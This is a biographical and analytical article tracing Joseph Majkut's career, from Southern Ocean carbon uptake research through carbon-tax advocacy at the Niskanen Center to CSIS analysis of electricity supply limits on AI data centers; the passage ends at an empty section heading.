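# Joseph Majkut: from climate science to energy security and the electricity demand of AI

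## Training in mathematics and research on ocean carbon

Joseph Majkut works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, where he directs the program on energy security and climate change. Much of his recent work concerns the electricity needs of artificial intelligence data centers. According to the American Geosciences Institute, he earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics at Harvey Mudd College in 2006 and spent the next two years at the Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. CSIS lists his Delft master's degree as applied mathematics, while the institute describes it as risk analysis and environmental modeling. He completed a PhD in atmospheric and oceanic sciences at Princeton in 2014 and worked in the US Senate from 2014 to 2015. He then led climate policy at the Niskanen Center, a small Washington think tank, before moving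 to CSIS in 2021.

Majkut was a chemical oceanographer, although his doctorate had "atmospheric" in its title. He studied how fast the carbon dioxide that people emit leaves the air and dissolves in the sea. *Implications of Carbon Cycle Feedbacks for Social Cost of Carbon* (Majkut, Sarmiento and colleagues, 2014) reports that the land and the ocean together remove carbon dioxide at nearly 50% of the rate at which fossil fuels add it. Scientists expect these natural sinks to weaken as the climate warms, partly because warm water holds less gas. Weaker sinks would leave more carbon dioxide in the air, causing more warming. Nobody knew how strong this feedback would be, and its strength affects how quickly emissions have to fall.

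### Thirty years of uptake from sparse data

Had the ocean's uptake been growing? Majkut, Sarmiento and Rodgers (2014), in *A growing oceanic carbon uptake*, tried to answer this for the years 1980 to 2009. Carbon dioxide crosses the sea surface when its partial pressure (the pressure that this one gas exerts, in millionths of an atmosphere, or µatm) differs between water and air. The flux is

$$\Phi = k_w\,(p_{\text{sea}} - p_{\text{air}})$$

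where $k_w$ depends mainly on wind speed and on how soluble the gas is. A few monitoring stations are enough to pin down $p_{\text{air}}$, because the atmosphere mixes well. For $p_{\text{sea}}$ researchers depend on readings from research cruises and volunteer ships, which go where they go. On a grid of boxes 5° of longitude by 4° of latitude, with one value per month from 1980 to 2005, the available readings covered less than 5% of the values needed. Ships had sampled large parts of the Southern Hemisphere once or twice, or never.

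A straight line through such data can mislead badly. If the early readings in some box happen to come from an El Niño year and the late ones from an ordinary year, the slope mostly reflects El Niño. Majkut and his coauthors therefore described each box with four terms:

$$p_{\text{sea}}(t) = A\,t + B + C\,S(t) + D\,V(t)$$

Here $A$ is the long-term trend, $B$ is the baseline, fixed at June 1995, $S$ is the seasonal cycle, and $V$ is the year-to-year variation. $C$ and $D$ scale the seasonal and year-to-year patterns to fit the readings. Earlier studies had generally included only the trend, baseline and seasonal cycle. The new term, $V$, came from an ocean model driven by the historical weather record, so that an El Niño in the model falls in the same months as the real one.

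They estimated the four numbers by Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior (a range of plausible values held before looking at the data) and revises it in light of the measurements. Six ocean model runs supplied the prior for $A$ and $B$. The team took the average across the runs as the first guess and their spread as its uncertainty, and tripled the spread for the trend because six runs are a small sample. The revision itself used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a kind of random walk. From a current set of values $x = (A, B, C, D)$ the algorithm proposes a nearby set $x'$ and moves there with probability

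$$\alpha = \min\left[1,\; \frac{p(x')\,L(x')}{p(x)\,L(x)}\right]$$

where $p$ is the prior probability and $L$ the likelihood of the actual readings if those values were true. The walk always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse fit, so over 50,000 steps it spends most of its time among values that suit both the models and the data. In one box in the eastern Pacific the trend went from a prior of 1.3 ± 0.5 µatm a year to 0.7 ± 0.2. Where ships had taken no readings, nothing moved the prior, and the result there is simply what the ocean models give.

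The team first tested the method on simulated data. They took the complete output of a climate model, kept only the points where real ships had taken measurements, and tried to recover the trends they already knew. Errors were 95% smaller than with straight-line fitting, mostly because of $V$. The method did less well where the prior was badly wrong. In 265 boxes, the prior trend was on the wrong side of the atmosphere's growth rate, and the data corrected only 156 of them. The test also favored the method, since the seasonal and year-to-year patterns came from the same model whose trends the team was trying to recover. They suggested treating the result as an upper limit on the method's performance.

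On the real data, they found an uptake of 2.3 ± 0.5 billion tons of carbon a year around 2000, growing by 0.4 ± 0.1 billion tons a year each decade. That growth would explain nearly half the increase other researchers had found in the land and ocean sinks combined.

The regional result for the Southern Ocean, the water around Antarctica, contradicted earlier studies. Le Quéré and colleagues had argued in 2007 that strengthening westerly winds were pulling up carbon-rich deep water and weakening the sink. In 2012 Lenton and colleagues found that the partial pressure of carbon dioxide at the surface was rising by 2.2 µatm a year, faster than the atmosphere's 1.6, a sign that the sink was weakening. Majkut and colleagues got 1.4 ± 0.5, implying a growing sink. To find out why their result differed, they sampled their reconstruction only at the places and months where ships had taken measurements,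 and fitted a straight line to those points. The slope was 2.23, almost the same as Lenton's. It fell to 1.50 when they corrected for the season of the readings, and to 1.45 when they also corrected for year-to-year variation.

The timing of the cruises could therefore have produced the earlier finding. This reply is strong but not conclusive, because the reconstruction relies most on ocean models in the region with the fewest readings. The atmospheric growth rate also falls within the error range, so the team could not claim a statistically significant difference for the region as a whole.

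They did not reject the wind hypothesis either. After separating out the effect of temperature, they found that the chemical part of the partial pressure rose faster than atmospheric carbon dioxide between about 50°S and 65°S, as the hypothesis predicts. But the surface had also cooled, and because cold water holds more carbon dioxide, the cooling more than offset the effect of the carbon coming up from below.

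Later work has mostly supported the direction of this result but changed the explanation. Physics Today's *The Southern Ocean's carbon sink gets stronger* (2015) reported on two studies in which the slowdown ended in 2002 and the sink regained its expected strength by 2012. If so, the weakening was real but temporary, and a thirty-year window would tend to average it out. Olivier and Haumann (2025), in *Southern Ocean freshening stalls deep ocean CO2 release in a changing climate*, noted that the decline expected from climate models has still not appeared. According to LMU Munich's *Low-salinity water in the Southern Ocean kept CO₂ locked away for decades* (2025), more carbon-rich deep water has risen since the 1990s, but fresher, lighter water on top has kept it below the surface. This agrees with Majkut's team about the upwelling and the persistence of the sink, but the main explanation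 is fresher surface water rather than cooling. Haumann told the Alfred Wegener Institute (2025) that more data, particularly from winter, are needed to confirm whether the deep ocean has released more carbon in recent years.

According to ocean model averages in *Low latency global carbon budget reveals a continuous decline of the land carbon sink* (2025), the world's oceans absorbed 2.44 ± 0.38 billion tons of carbon a year in recent years up to 2022. The Southern Ocean absorbed 1.06 ± 0.34 billion tons of that, over 40% of the total, and accounted for most of the uncertainty.

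### A simulated fleet of floats

Better statistics can only partly make up for missing readings, and Majkut's other 2014 paper was about collecting more. In *An observing system simulation for Southern Ocean carbon dioxide uptake*, Majkut, Carter and colleagues (2014) pointed out that two estimates built from the same ship data differed by 0.3 billion tons a year, nearly 30% of the region's uptake, and that there were too few readings to tell which was closer. Engineers were then fitting chemical sensors to autonomous floats, which drift at depth and rise to the surface to transmit their data. The question was how many floats it would take to settle the disagreement.

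The team answered with a simulation that treated five years of output from a climate model as the true ocean. They scattered 200 virtual floats at random south of 30°S, and each float stayed in place and sampled the flux once a month. They added a random error of 20% to every sample, which is about the uncertainty in converting partial pressure into a flux. They then estimated the flux between the floats, added up the total, and compared it with the model's actual total. They repeated this 1,000 times with the floats in new places.

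The typical error was 0.07 billion tons a year for annual totals and 0.1 for monthly ones. (The discussion section swaps the two figures, and the trend calculation uses 0.07 as the monthly error, but annual totals should be more certain because monthly errors partly cancel over a year.) Both figures are far below the existing disagreement of 0.3. The error in the monthly total exceeded 0.2 with 50 floats and fell below 0.05 with 500, but most of the improvement came before 200. The share of the region where local estimates stayed poor fell from 34% with 50 floats to 9% with 200 and 4% with 500. The team recommended 150 to 200 floats.

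Trends are much harder to catch than totals. The smallest trend that a series of $n$ years can reveal is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma}{n^{3/2}}\sqrt{\frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the error in each monthly estimate and $\varphi$ measures how far each value resembles the one before it. In the climate model $\varphi$ was 0.5, which makes the smallest detectable trend 1.73 times larger than it would be if successive values were independent. The expected growth of the Southern Ocean sink, 0.2 billion tons a year per decade, would take 13 years of unbroken monthly data to detect. A weakening of the size that Le Quéré and colleagues had proposed, 0.08, would take 24 years, and the 0.02 in typical climate projections at least 60. A fleet of floats could therefore measure the sink fairly soon, but a government waiting for it to confirm a climate-driven decline would wait for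 decades.

The real fleet soon followed, when the Southern Ocean Carbon and Climate Observations and Modeling project (SOCCOM) began in 2014. Its initial goal of 180 floats was based on Majkut's results, according to Sarmiento, Johnson and colleagues (2023) in *The Southern Ocean carbon and climate observations and modeling (SOCCOM) project*. By 2023, the project had deployed more than 260 floats and collected over 27,000 profiles of the water column down to 2,000 meters. The number of floats working at the same time peaked at 152 in 2020, short of the goal, because a power management fault drained the batteries early in the most common type of float and the pandemic then slowed replacements.

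The sensors pose a more serious problem. Float data implied that the Southern Ocean releases a net 0.3 billion tons of carbon a year, whereas aircraft measurements gave an uptake of 0.53 ± 0.23 billion tons south of 45°S, close to the ship-based estimates. *A systematic bias in float pH leads to overestimation of derived pCO2* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares floats with nearby ship measurements through the whole water column, with special attention to old deep water that human emissions have barely touched. It concludes that the floats' acidity readings are systematically off, which makes the calculated partial pressure too high and the uptake too low. Earlier comparisons had mostly put the excess between 4 and 14 µatm, which matters a great deal because the flux depends on a small difference in partial pressure between sea and air.

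The 2014 simulation could not have detected an offset shared by all the floats, because its errors were random and independent from one sample to the next. Averaging over 200 floats shrinks errors of that kind but does not reduce a shared offset. The estimate of how many floats to deploy may well have been right, but the predicted precision depended on a calibration that the sensors have apparently not had.

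### The value of a measurement

Majkut's interest in policy grew during this work. He was a graduate student during the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, and he earned a certificate in science, technology and environmental policy with his doctorate. In My Climate Journey's *Episode 39*, a podcast interview he gave while at Niskanen, he recalled that papers on ocean carbon always contained a line about how better measurements would help governments meet their climate targets. It bothered him that this was "a fairly non quantitative statement," and he wanted to know how big the benefit was.

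Majkut wanted to estimate what economists call the value of information, which is how much a measurement made before a decision improves the outcome on average. A measurement that could never change the decision has no value in this sense. The last chapter of his thesis, *Variability and Trends in the Carbon Cycle* (2014), applied the idea to the carbon cycle, and Majkut, Kopp and colleagues gave dollar figures for this value in *Carbon Cycle Feedbacks and the Social Cost of Carbon*.

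They used DICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus in which economic activity produces emissions, emissions cause warming, warming slows growth, and a planner decides how much to spend on cutting emissions. They added an uncertain carbon cycle and two rival estimates of how much carbon dioxide land clearing had released in the past. If land clearing released more, forests and oceans must have absorbed more to leave the amount we observe in the atmosphere. The amplifying feedback is then weaker, and the planner can cut emissions less. Finding out which estimate was correct was worth between about $120 billion and $420 billion in 2005 dollars, much more than even an expensive monitoring system would cost. The value was higher for a planner more averse to risk.

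The calculation assumes that a single decision maker sets climate policy with DICE and does what the model recommends. Majkut came to see this assumption as the weak point. On the podcast he illustrated it with a choice between cutting emissions by 3% a year and by 5%, percentages he chose only as examples. If measurements show that the ocean will keep absorbing carbon, 3% is enough, and if they show the problem is worse than expected, the world should aim for 5%. But the world was doing neither, and emissions were still rising. He said he had been working hard on "hypothetical changes to a first best climate policy that exists in a computer." By his own definition of value, a measurement that helps someone choose between the two rates has no value if nobody is making that choice.

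That left him wondering why the information he and his colleagues produced was not reaching the people who made decisions. He put it to My Climate Journey as "What's the blocking agent?" He applied for a fellowship through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which each year places a few dozen scientists with doctorates in congressional offices. The American Geosciences Institute also supported him. In the institute's *Princeton Doctoral Candidate Selected as William L. Fisher Congressional Geoscience Fellow*, he said he wanted "a mature understanding of how science and engineering inform public policy."

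Majkut spent 2014–2015 in the office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, for whom climate change was a leading issue. He found that he enjoyed policy analysis and was good at it, though he doubted that he belonged in politics. He liked that people there still sought out expertise, even though the setting was very different from a university. His family wanted to stay in Washington, and as the fellowship ended he took a job at the Niskanen Center.

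## Carbon pricing at the Niskanen Center

Majkut joined the Niskanen Center around the start of 2016. Jerry Taylor had founded it in 2014 after more than two decades at the Cato Institute, a large libertarian think tank, where he ran energy and environmental policy and argued against government action on climate change. Majkut told My Climate Journey that Taylor had relied on scientific claims from experts he trusted, but that the claims did not hold up when he checked them against specialists' work. Taylor's economic argument, that cutting emissions would cost far too much, then weakened too.

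In a 2015 paper, "The Conservative Case for a Carbon Tax", Taylor proposed that conservatives accept a carbon tax, a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide emitted. In return, Congress would end the power of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases, abolish green energy subsidies, and cut other taxes by as much as the carbon tax raised.

Majkut took the job partly because Taylor had changed his mind. Majkut said people in Washington very rarely reversed themselves in public on a question of fact.

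The Niskanen Center tried to persuade legislators, their staffs and the experts who advise them directly, while many Washington think tanks try to move public opinion through books and the media and expect legislators to follow. It concentrated on Republicans because nearly all carbon pricing bills had come from Democrats, and because Majkut thought the right was short of analysis that matched academic research. As director of climate policy, he briefed Republican members of Congress and their aides on climate science, argued with skeptics in public, and analyzed the effects of different carbon tax designs. In the center's *Climate Policy and Litigation Program Report* (2019), written for a funder, the staff claimed a good deal of influence but admitted that they could rarely know whether their work had changed a particular person's mind.

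### The case for a lasting price

Majkut expected decarbonizing the economy to take about 30 years, because it means replacing power plants, vehicles and factories. But American climate policy then relied mainly on EPA rules. The Supreme Court had held that the agency must regulate greenhouse gases if it finds that they endanger health and welfare, but each president has wide freedom in how to do it. The Obama administration wrote rules for cars and power plants, and by 2019 the Trump administration was undoing them. Majkut expected such reversals to continue for as long as the policy depended on who was president.

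Majkut wanted Congress to set the price or the target for decades ahead and leave presidents to carry it out. A later Congress can repeal a tax as easily as any other law, so he also wanted Republicans involved from the first draft, with a stake in the result, rather than a few added at the final vote. But this lets the more reluctant party block a bill, and he agreed that each year of delay made the problem worse.

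Majkut favored a carbon price because emissions come from almost everything people do, including eating a hamburger and turning on a light. No agency can work out the cheapest way to cut emissions in every case, but households and companies can each find their own if fuels cost more in proportion to their carbon.

In Majkut's account, designing a carbon price means deciding how high it is, who pays it, how the government uses the money, which existing policies stay, and how officials run the system. He preferred a tax to cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. A permit system needs a large exchange, rules about what counts as a credit, and a decision about who gets permits free. A tax avoids most of that, but unlike a cap, it fixes only the price of emissions and not their quantity.

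Majkut took no side on how to use the revenue from a carbon price. The government could return it as equal payments to every household, cut payroll taxes, or spend it, and he thought nobody had yet found the use that would win political support and keep it. "The carbon price is our horse," he told the podcast. He had in mind the Waxman-Markey cap-and-trade bill of 2009. Companies and environmental groups had tried to settle its terms among themselves, but the legislative process contorted their compromise, and the bill never became law. He preferred to tell members of Congress what each option would do in their districts and let them bargain. Niskanen was less hands-off than this suggests, though, because it had already drafted its own model bill.

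### The MARKET CHOICE Act

Representative Carlos Curbelo, a Florida Republican, introduced the MARKET CHOICE Act, based on that model, on July 23, 2018. According to the Niskanen Center, the bill would have taxed about 85% of US greenhouse gas emissions at $24 a ton, rising by 2% a year on top of inflation. It would have abolished the federal tax on gasoline and diesel, which pays for highways, and given 70% of the new revenue to the highway fund. The rest would have gone to climate adaptation, energy research and help for those hurt by the tax, including 10% for low-income households.

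The bill also suspended EPA regulation of greenhouse gases from power plants and factories for 12 years, provided that emissions stayed below set targets. If emissions exceeded the targets, the tax would rise automatically, and the agency would regain its powers only if emissions were still too high after that. These conditions partly made up for the lack of a cap on emissions.

What would $24 a ton do to the price of electricity? It comes to 2.4 cents per kilogram of carbon dioxide. Assume that a coal plant emits about 1 kilogram for each kilowatt-hour it generates and an efficient gas plant about 0.4. The added cost per kilowatt-hour is then

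$$\text{coal: } 2.4 \times 1.0 = 2.4 \text{ cents} \qquad\quad \text{gas: } 2.4 \times 0.4 \approx 1.0 \text{ cent}$$

Coal would become 1.4 cents more expensive relative to gas, and 2.4 cents more expensive relative to wind, solar or nuclear power, which would not be charged. Grid operators generally run the cheapest available plants first, so coal plants would run less. Drivers would hardly notice the change. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases just under 9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which would add about 21 cents to the price, but the bill also removed a tax of about 18 cents.

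The modeling shows the same pattern. *Emissions, Energy, and Economic Implications of the Curbelo Carbon Tax Proposal* (Kaufman, Larsen and Mohan, 2018), a Columbia University study, found that more than two-thirds of the reductions would come from electricity. It projected that total US emissions would be 27–32% below their 2005 level by 2025, compared with 18–22% under existing policy, and 30–40% below it by 2030. Electricity prices would be 5–10% higher in 2030, and gasoline prices less than 10 cents a gallon higher. The economy would be 0.1–0.2% smaller through the 2020s, but the poorest households would be better off. *Considering a Carbon Tax–Gasoline Tax Swap* (Hafstead, 2018) projected that power plant emissions would be 56% below 2005 levels in 2030. The EPA had expected a 32% reduction from Obama's Clean Power Plan.

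So the bill would have cut emissions more than the regulations it replaced, but its carbon price was low compared with the estimates Majkut cited in 2020. Starting at $24 and rising 2% a year, the price would have reached only about $29 by 2030. The research he cited, by Kaufman and others, estimated that a path to net-zero emissions would need a price of $77 to $124 by 2030.

### Objections from the right

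The publisher Steve Forbes attacked the bill in *The Hill* as a costly new tax that would slow growth, hand power to the EPA and invite Democrats to raise it later. Majkut (2018), in *Why Republicans Should Lead on Carbon Pricing*, replied point by point. He argued that Republican and business leaders had themselves proposed raising the gas tax by 15 or 25 cents a gallon to pay for roads, which would cost drivers more than the bill would. Congress's tax staff had expected the 2017 tax cuts to add 0.8% to the economy, and one of the models they used also produced the Columbia estimates. On that comparison, the carbon tax would take back between an eighth and a quarter of the gain. The EPA would only measure emissions, under criteria written into the law. Congress could raise the carbon tax later, as it can any tax.

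The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market group generally opposed to carbon taxes, praised the tone of his reply but disputed much of its substance. Majkut had written that the bill would not "crimp the energy boom," but the Columbia study projected that natural gas output in 2030 would be 5–8% lower than it would otherwise have been. That is a small reduction relative to a forecast, but it contradicts his claim. The institute also criticized his remark that polluters were violating other people's rights, objecting that a tax neither stops the violation nor compensates the victims, and that Majkut had offered no theory of rights. This is a fair criticism of the remark, though his case rested mainly on costs and benefits.

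In a second article, the Institute for Energy Research compared the bill with the terms Taylor had set in 2015. Taylor had asked for a permanent end to EPA authority over greenhouse gases, but the bill suspended only part of it, until 2033. He had also wanted the revenue returned through other tax cuts, while Curbelo would spend most of it. The institute did not accuse Niskanen of hypocrisy, since positions can change, but the deal offered to conservatives had clearly become worse. In 2019 Majkut thought that a successful tax would probably return at least some of the money, and that Niskanen could work with bills that did not return all of it.

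They disagreed most sharply about voter support for the tax. Majkut pointed to a poll in which 68% of people in one sponsor's district wanted fossil fuel companies to pay a carbon tax. The institute answered that people say this until they see their electric bills. Curbelo lost his seat that November, but his district leaned Democratic, so his loss is weak evidence of how voters felt about the tax.

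### Testimony to the House

On February 13, 2019, Majkut testified before the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology at its first climate hearing of the new Congress. The committee's Republicans had chosen him as their witness, although its previous Republican chairman had been a prominent climate skeptic. In the hearing transcript, *The State of Climate Science and Why It Matters* (2019), Bill Foster, a Democrat and physicist, thanked the Republicans for picking a scientist with mainstream views. Robert Kopp, Majkut's coauthor on the value of carbon cycle research, sat on the same panel.

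Majkut told the committee that climate change was real, emissions were driving it, and the world would probably miss its targets. In his written statement, in the Niskanen Center's *Joseph Majkut Testifies About the State of Climate Science* (2019), he wrote that the world could emit another 420 to 770 billion tons of carbon dioxide and still keep warming to 1.5°C. At 42 billion tons a year, that would last 10 to 18 years. He also thought the worst emissions scenario was unlikely, because clean technology was improving. He described climate change as a chronic condition to manage, and asked for research on local risks, carbon capture, carbon removal from the air, and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet).

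Frank Lucas, the senior Republican on the committee and a farmer, asked how the country could prepare better. Majkut answered that a 30-year projection may not help a farmer decide what to do this year, but someone designing a water system needs one. He was applying the value-of-information test from his thesis.

He left the carbon tax out of his prepared statement, perhaps because this committee oversees research, not taxes. When a member asked how to encourage energy innovation, he mentioned a carbon price and "smarter regulations" as options. He was blunter about the Green New Deal, a Democratic resolution that combined rapid decarbonization with broad social programs, calling it "a broad progressive agenda greenwashed by some climate details." Inside Climate News' *With Democrats in Charge, House Science Committee Talks About Climate Science* reported a subtle shift among the Republicans,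 with younger members accepting the evidence that people were causing global warming.

### Objections from the left

By 2020 the stronger challenge came from people who wanted faster action. In the *Boston Review* essay "The Trouble With Carbon Pricing", the political scientists Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes argued that carbon prices had proved hard to enact, too low to do much, and too unpopular to last. A tax imposes visible costs at once, while its benefits are spread out and come later. They wanted governments to start with the benefits, through large clean energy subsidies, and to add standards for each industry and lawsuits against polluters. The people who gained would then defend the policy and push for more.

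Majkut (2020), in *The Immediate Case for a Carbon Price*, replied that the supporters they hoped to create already existed, because clean energy was big business and much of industry, including large oil companies, now endorsed carbon pricing. This was the weakest part of his answer. The Carbon Tax Center, an advocacy group that otherwise liked the essay, rejected it, pointing out that signing a policy paper is very different from using political influence to support a bill.

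His arguments on speed and cost were better. He estimated that the Treasury could write the rules for a $50 tax in about a year, and Congress plainly has the power to tax, whereas agencies would spend years drafting complex regulations and defending them in court. He cited a disputed estimate that state renewable energy requirements cut emissions at a cost of $115 to $530 a ton, a cost hidden in customers' power bills. Returning the tax revenue in equal payments would leave more than 70% of households with a lower total tax burden. He did not accept that carbon prices had to be low, since nine of the ten carbon pricing bills then before Congress set a price above $36 a ton for 2025.

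Majkut conceded that no country had solved the problem with a carbon price alone, and proposed combining it with standards and subsidies. Niskanen was already using litigation, another of his opponents' tools. Its lawyers represented Boulder and two Colorado counties in suits seeking climate damages from fossil fuel companies.

### What became of the tax

None of the ten bills became law. Curbelo's had already died in committee with three sponsors, all Republicans, according to LegiScan's *US HB6463* (2018). In February 2021, when Democrats controlled Congress, Majkut coauthored a study of a carbon tax under budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple Senate majority pass tax and spending laws. This offered Democrats a way to pass a tax without the bipartisan support he had called essential.

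Mildenberger and Stokes had judged correctly what Congress could pass. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 followed the approach they preferred, with large subsidies for clean energy and no general price on carbon dioxide. But the act passed on Democratic votes alone, and in 2025 a Republican Congress cut short many of its tax credits, as Majkut had predicted would happen to climate policy made by one party.

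Republican support for a carbon tax did not grow as Niskanen had hoped. In March 2024 the House passed a non-binding resolution condemning the idea. Inglis (2024), who leads a group of conservatives concerned about the climate, expressed his dismay in *Avoiding The Judgment Of History*. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Salud Carbajal, a California Democrat, nevertheless reintroduced the MARKET CHOICE Act in May 2025. According to the Niskanen Center (2025), the tax would now start at $40 a ton and rise by 5% a year plus inflation, reaching about $65 in today's money after ten years. The bill would also put a matching charge on imports.

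Liza Reed, who by then held Majkut's old job, gave Niskanen's endorsement. She and Majkut had worked together on one of his last projects there, an August 2021 study of how the United States could build the infrastructure for clean energy.

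## CSIS and the case that electricity limits American AI

CSIS announced Majkut's appointment on September 7, 2021. In the announcement (CSIS, 2021), the center's president, John Hamre, said it had chosen Majkut because he understood the energy transition under way, and cited his research and bipartisan recommendations. Majkut said he wanted to work on how American policy and diplomacy could serve the country's strategic and economic interests while the world moved to a low-carbon economy. His work at Niskanen had mostly been about cutting emissions at low cost. The new job added energy security, which covers who supplies energy to whom and what happens when supplies stop.

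Less than six months later, Russia invaded Ukraine, and Europe had to replace Russian pipeline gas. Majkut and his colleagues studied the American liquefied natural gas (gas cooled until ships can carry it) that replaced it. The program also studied the European Union's plan to charge importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods. Majkut was therefore still working on carbon pricing, but now as a policy of other countries that affected American exporters. In *An Energy Strategy for National Renewal*, Majkut (2025) drew on both subjects and called carbon pricing in the United States "politically elusive."

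### From factories to data centers

The program took up electricity demand partly because of new factories. By April 2024, companies had announced $368 billion of semiconductor plants in the United States and $84 billion of plants for electric vehicles and their batteries. CSIS's *Meeting the Energy Demands of Economic Competition* estimated that one chip factory in Arizona would need more than a gigawatt (GW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Grid planners call a single customer of this size a large load, because it is big enough to change what they have to build. Gigawatts measure power at a given moment, while terawatt-hours (TWh) measure energy over time, and 1 GW running all year gives 8.76 TWh.

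The program hosted a discussion of rising demand with Rob Gramlich, a grid consultant, and Brian Janous, formerly in charge of energy at Microsoft. Afterwards, CSIS's *Electric Demand Growth and a New Strategic Lens* presented rising demand as a matter of national strategy. CSIS's *Strategic Perspectives on U.S. Electric Demand Growth* added that the main danger for federal policymakers was building too little, since demand can grow only as fast as the power system allows.

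In October 2024, Cy McGeady, a fellow in Majkut's program, wrote *Powering the Commanding Heights* for CSIS. He expected electricity demand to grow because of new factories, data centers, and the switch to electric cars and heating. In an illustration that he said was not a forecast, data centers and electric vehicles each added 300 TWh of demand by 2034. He also wrote that nobody knew how fast better efficiency would offset the growth of AI.

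Majkut then modeled AI data centers through 2030 with Karl Smith, an economic policy consultant, and others. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* examined whether a shortage of money, chips or electricity would stop the AI boom. In its three scenarios, rapid growth would last two years, like the dot-com boom, five years, like the spread of personal computers, or eight or more, like the Second Industrial Revolution. In the most aggressive scenario, companies would spend $2.35 trillion by 2030, and AI data centers' electricity demand would rise from 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW. In the lowest, demand would reach about 50 GW. Raising the money looked possible, since depreciation and interest would roughly equal what companies would save if AI made software engineers 42% more productive. The supply of chips looked manageable too, so the expansion depended on electricity.

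### The argument of the March 2025 paper

McGeady, Majkut and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* that electricity was now the tightest limit on American computing. The other authors were Smith and Barath Harithas, a senior fellow in CSIS's economics program.

They began with demand. The country's electricity use had barely grown since 2007, and companies, regulators and planners had got used to that. Data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of US demand, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip orders and construction sites, had counted over 80 GW of data center capacity that could open by 2030. (This covers data centers of every kind and comes from a list of projects. The 84 GW is for AI alone and comes from a model, so the two figures only look like the same estimate.)

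The paper focuses on speed-to-power, the time a planned data center must wait before it receives electricity. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, the wait was as long as seven years. Rather than wait in Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI rented mobile gas generators, which cost far more to run per unit of electricity than a large power plant.

Paying so much more can make sense because power is a small part of the total cost of an AI data center. Majkut later put the shares at roughly 80% for the chips, 15% for the building and 5% for power. Doubling the price of power would raise the total by only about 5%, while expensive chips lose value every month they sit idle. The Memphis example therefore supports the claim that developers care more about time than price. It also shows that a company with enough money can get around the queue, so the limit is less absolute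 than the word "bottleneck" implies.

### Why more power plants did not mean more spare power

Since 2010, American power plants had grown by 172 GW to a total of 1,318 GW, which makes a shortage hard to understand. But that total counts what plants could produce under ideal conditions, and a solar farm produces nothing on a winter evening. Planners use effective capacity, the share of a plant's rated output that they count on when demand is highest. McGeady and colleagues took the shares that PJM, the largest American grid operator, uses for its own region and applied them to the whole country. If $f$ is that share, then counting on 1 GW at the peak takes

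$$\frac{1}{f}\ \text{GW}$$

of rated capacity.

| Source | Share counted at peak | Rated capacity needed for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 95% | 1.1 GW |
| Coal | 84% | 1.2 GW |
| Gas | 78% | 1.3 GW |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 2.9 GW |
| Solar, without storage | 13% | 7.7 GW |

Suppose a utility closes a 1 GW coal plant. It loses 0.84 GW of effective capacity and needs about 6.5 GW of solar panels to replace it. The grid's installed capacity has grown by 5.5 GW, but it can serve no more demand on its hardest day than before. The paper concluded that something like this had happened nationally, and that effective capacity had stagnated or even fallen since 2010.

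They called the adjustment rough because each operator uses its own shares. Solar may well deserve more credit where demand peaks on summer afternoons, and batteries can move its output into the evening. The direction of the result is still convincing, since coal plants closed and most of what replaced them was gas, wind and solar.

They concluded from this that the country had effectively no spare capacity, apart from local exceptions. Each new gigawatt of data centers would need a new gigawatt of effective capacity in the same planning region. A surplus in another region helps only if there is enough interregional transmission, the high-voltage lines that carry power between separately planned parts of the grid.

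This conclusion is about peak hours. The 2023 figures imply that US demand totaled about 4,000 TWh, an average of roughly 457 GW, while the national peak in 2024 was 745 GW. Much of the equipment is therefore idle for most of the year. A data center could connect without a matching new power plant if its operator agreed to cut demand during peak hours. Majkut, McGeady and Avrey Callis made this point in Hitachi Research Institute's *Challenges and Opportunities at the Intersection of AI and Energy*. Operators had refused such deals because computing was worth far more than what the grid paid them to stop, but they might accept in return for a faster connection. The rule of a gigawatt for a gigawatt therefore holds only for data centers whose operators insist on full power at all times.

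New supply was also slow to arrive. Gas turbine manufacturers had orders stretching past 2028, so a plant ordered in early 2025 was unlikely to run before 2030. New reactors would contribute little until the 2030s. Solar was quick to build, with a record 30 GW added in 2024, but it contributed little when demand peaked. Some developers had turned to co-location, siting a data center beside a power plant that supplies it directly. If the plant already served the public, though, this left less capacity for other customers.

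The paper therefore describes an advantage in keeping coal plants open longer. A utility that closes one must replace it before serving new customers, so each delayed closure frees new plants to supply data centers. The paper adds that delaying closures only postpones the problem, since 70% of the coal fleet was at least 40 years old. It ends with federal proposals, mostly on permitting, nuclear power and the grid.

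### The 800 TWh figure

According to McGeady and colleagues, the "over 80 GW" of new data centers could use over 800 TWh a year and would raise national demand by 3% annually. But 80 GW running all year comes to

$$80 \times 8.76 \approx 701\ \text{TWh}$$

They did not explain the difference. It most likely comes from their regional table, in which data center capacity grows by 92 GW, from 32 GW in 2024 to 124 GW in 2030. Running constantly, 92 GW would use about 806 TWh a year (92 × 8.76). The growth rate also fits, since adding 806 TWh to 4,000 TWh over six years gives 3.1% a year.

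A larger problem is that the calculation is based on every data center running at full capacity all year, and the paper's other numbers suggest that they don't. Data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, an average of 20 GW, well below the 32 GW of capacity that SemiAnalysis counted a year later. The Berkeley laboratory expected data centers to have 74 to 132 GW of capacity in 2028 and to use 6.7–12% of the country's electricity. Those ranges are consistent only if data centers draw roughly half their capacity on average.

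If the new sites run at half to two-thirds of capacity, 92 GW would add about 400 to 540 TWh, and national demand would grow by 1.6–2.1% a year instead of 3%. Majkut expects very large AI data centers to run close to full capacity because their chips are expensive, so the increase could be larger, but 800 TWh is best read as an upper limit. Even these lower growth rates would be a sharp change after two decades of flat demand.

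### Do the forecasts run too high?

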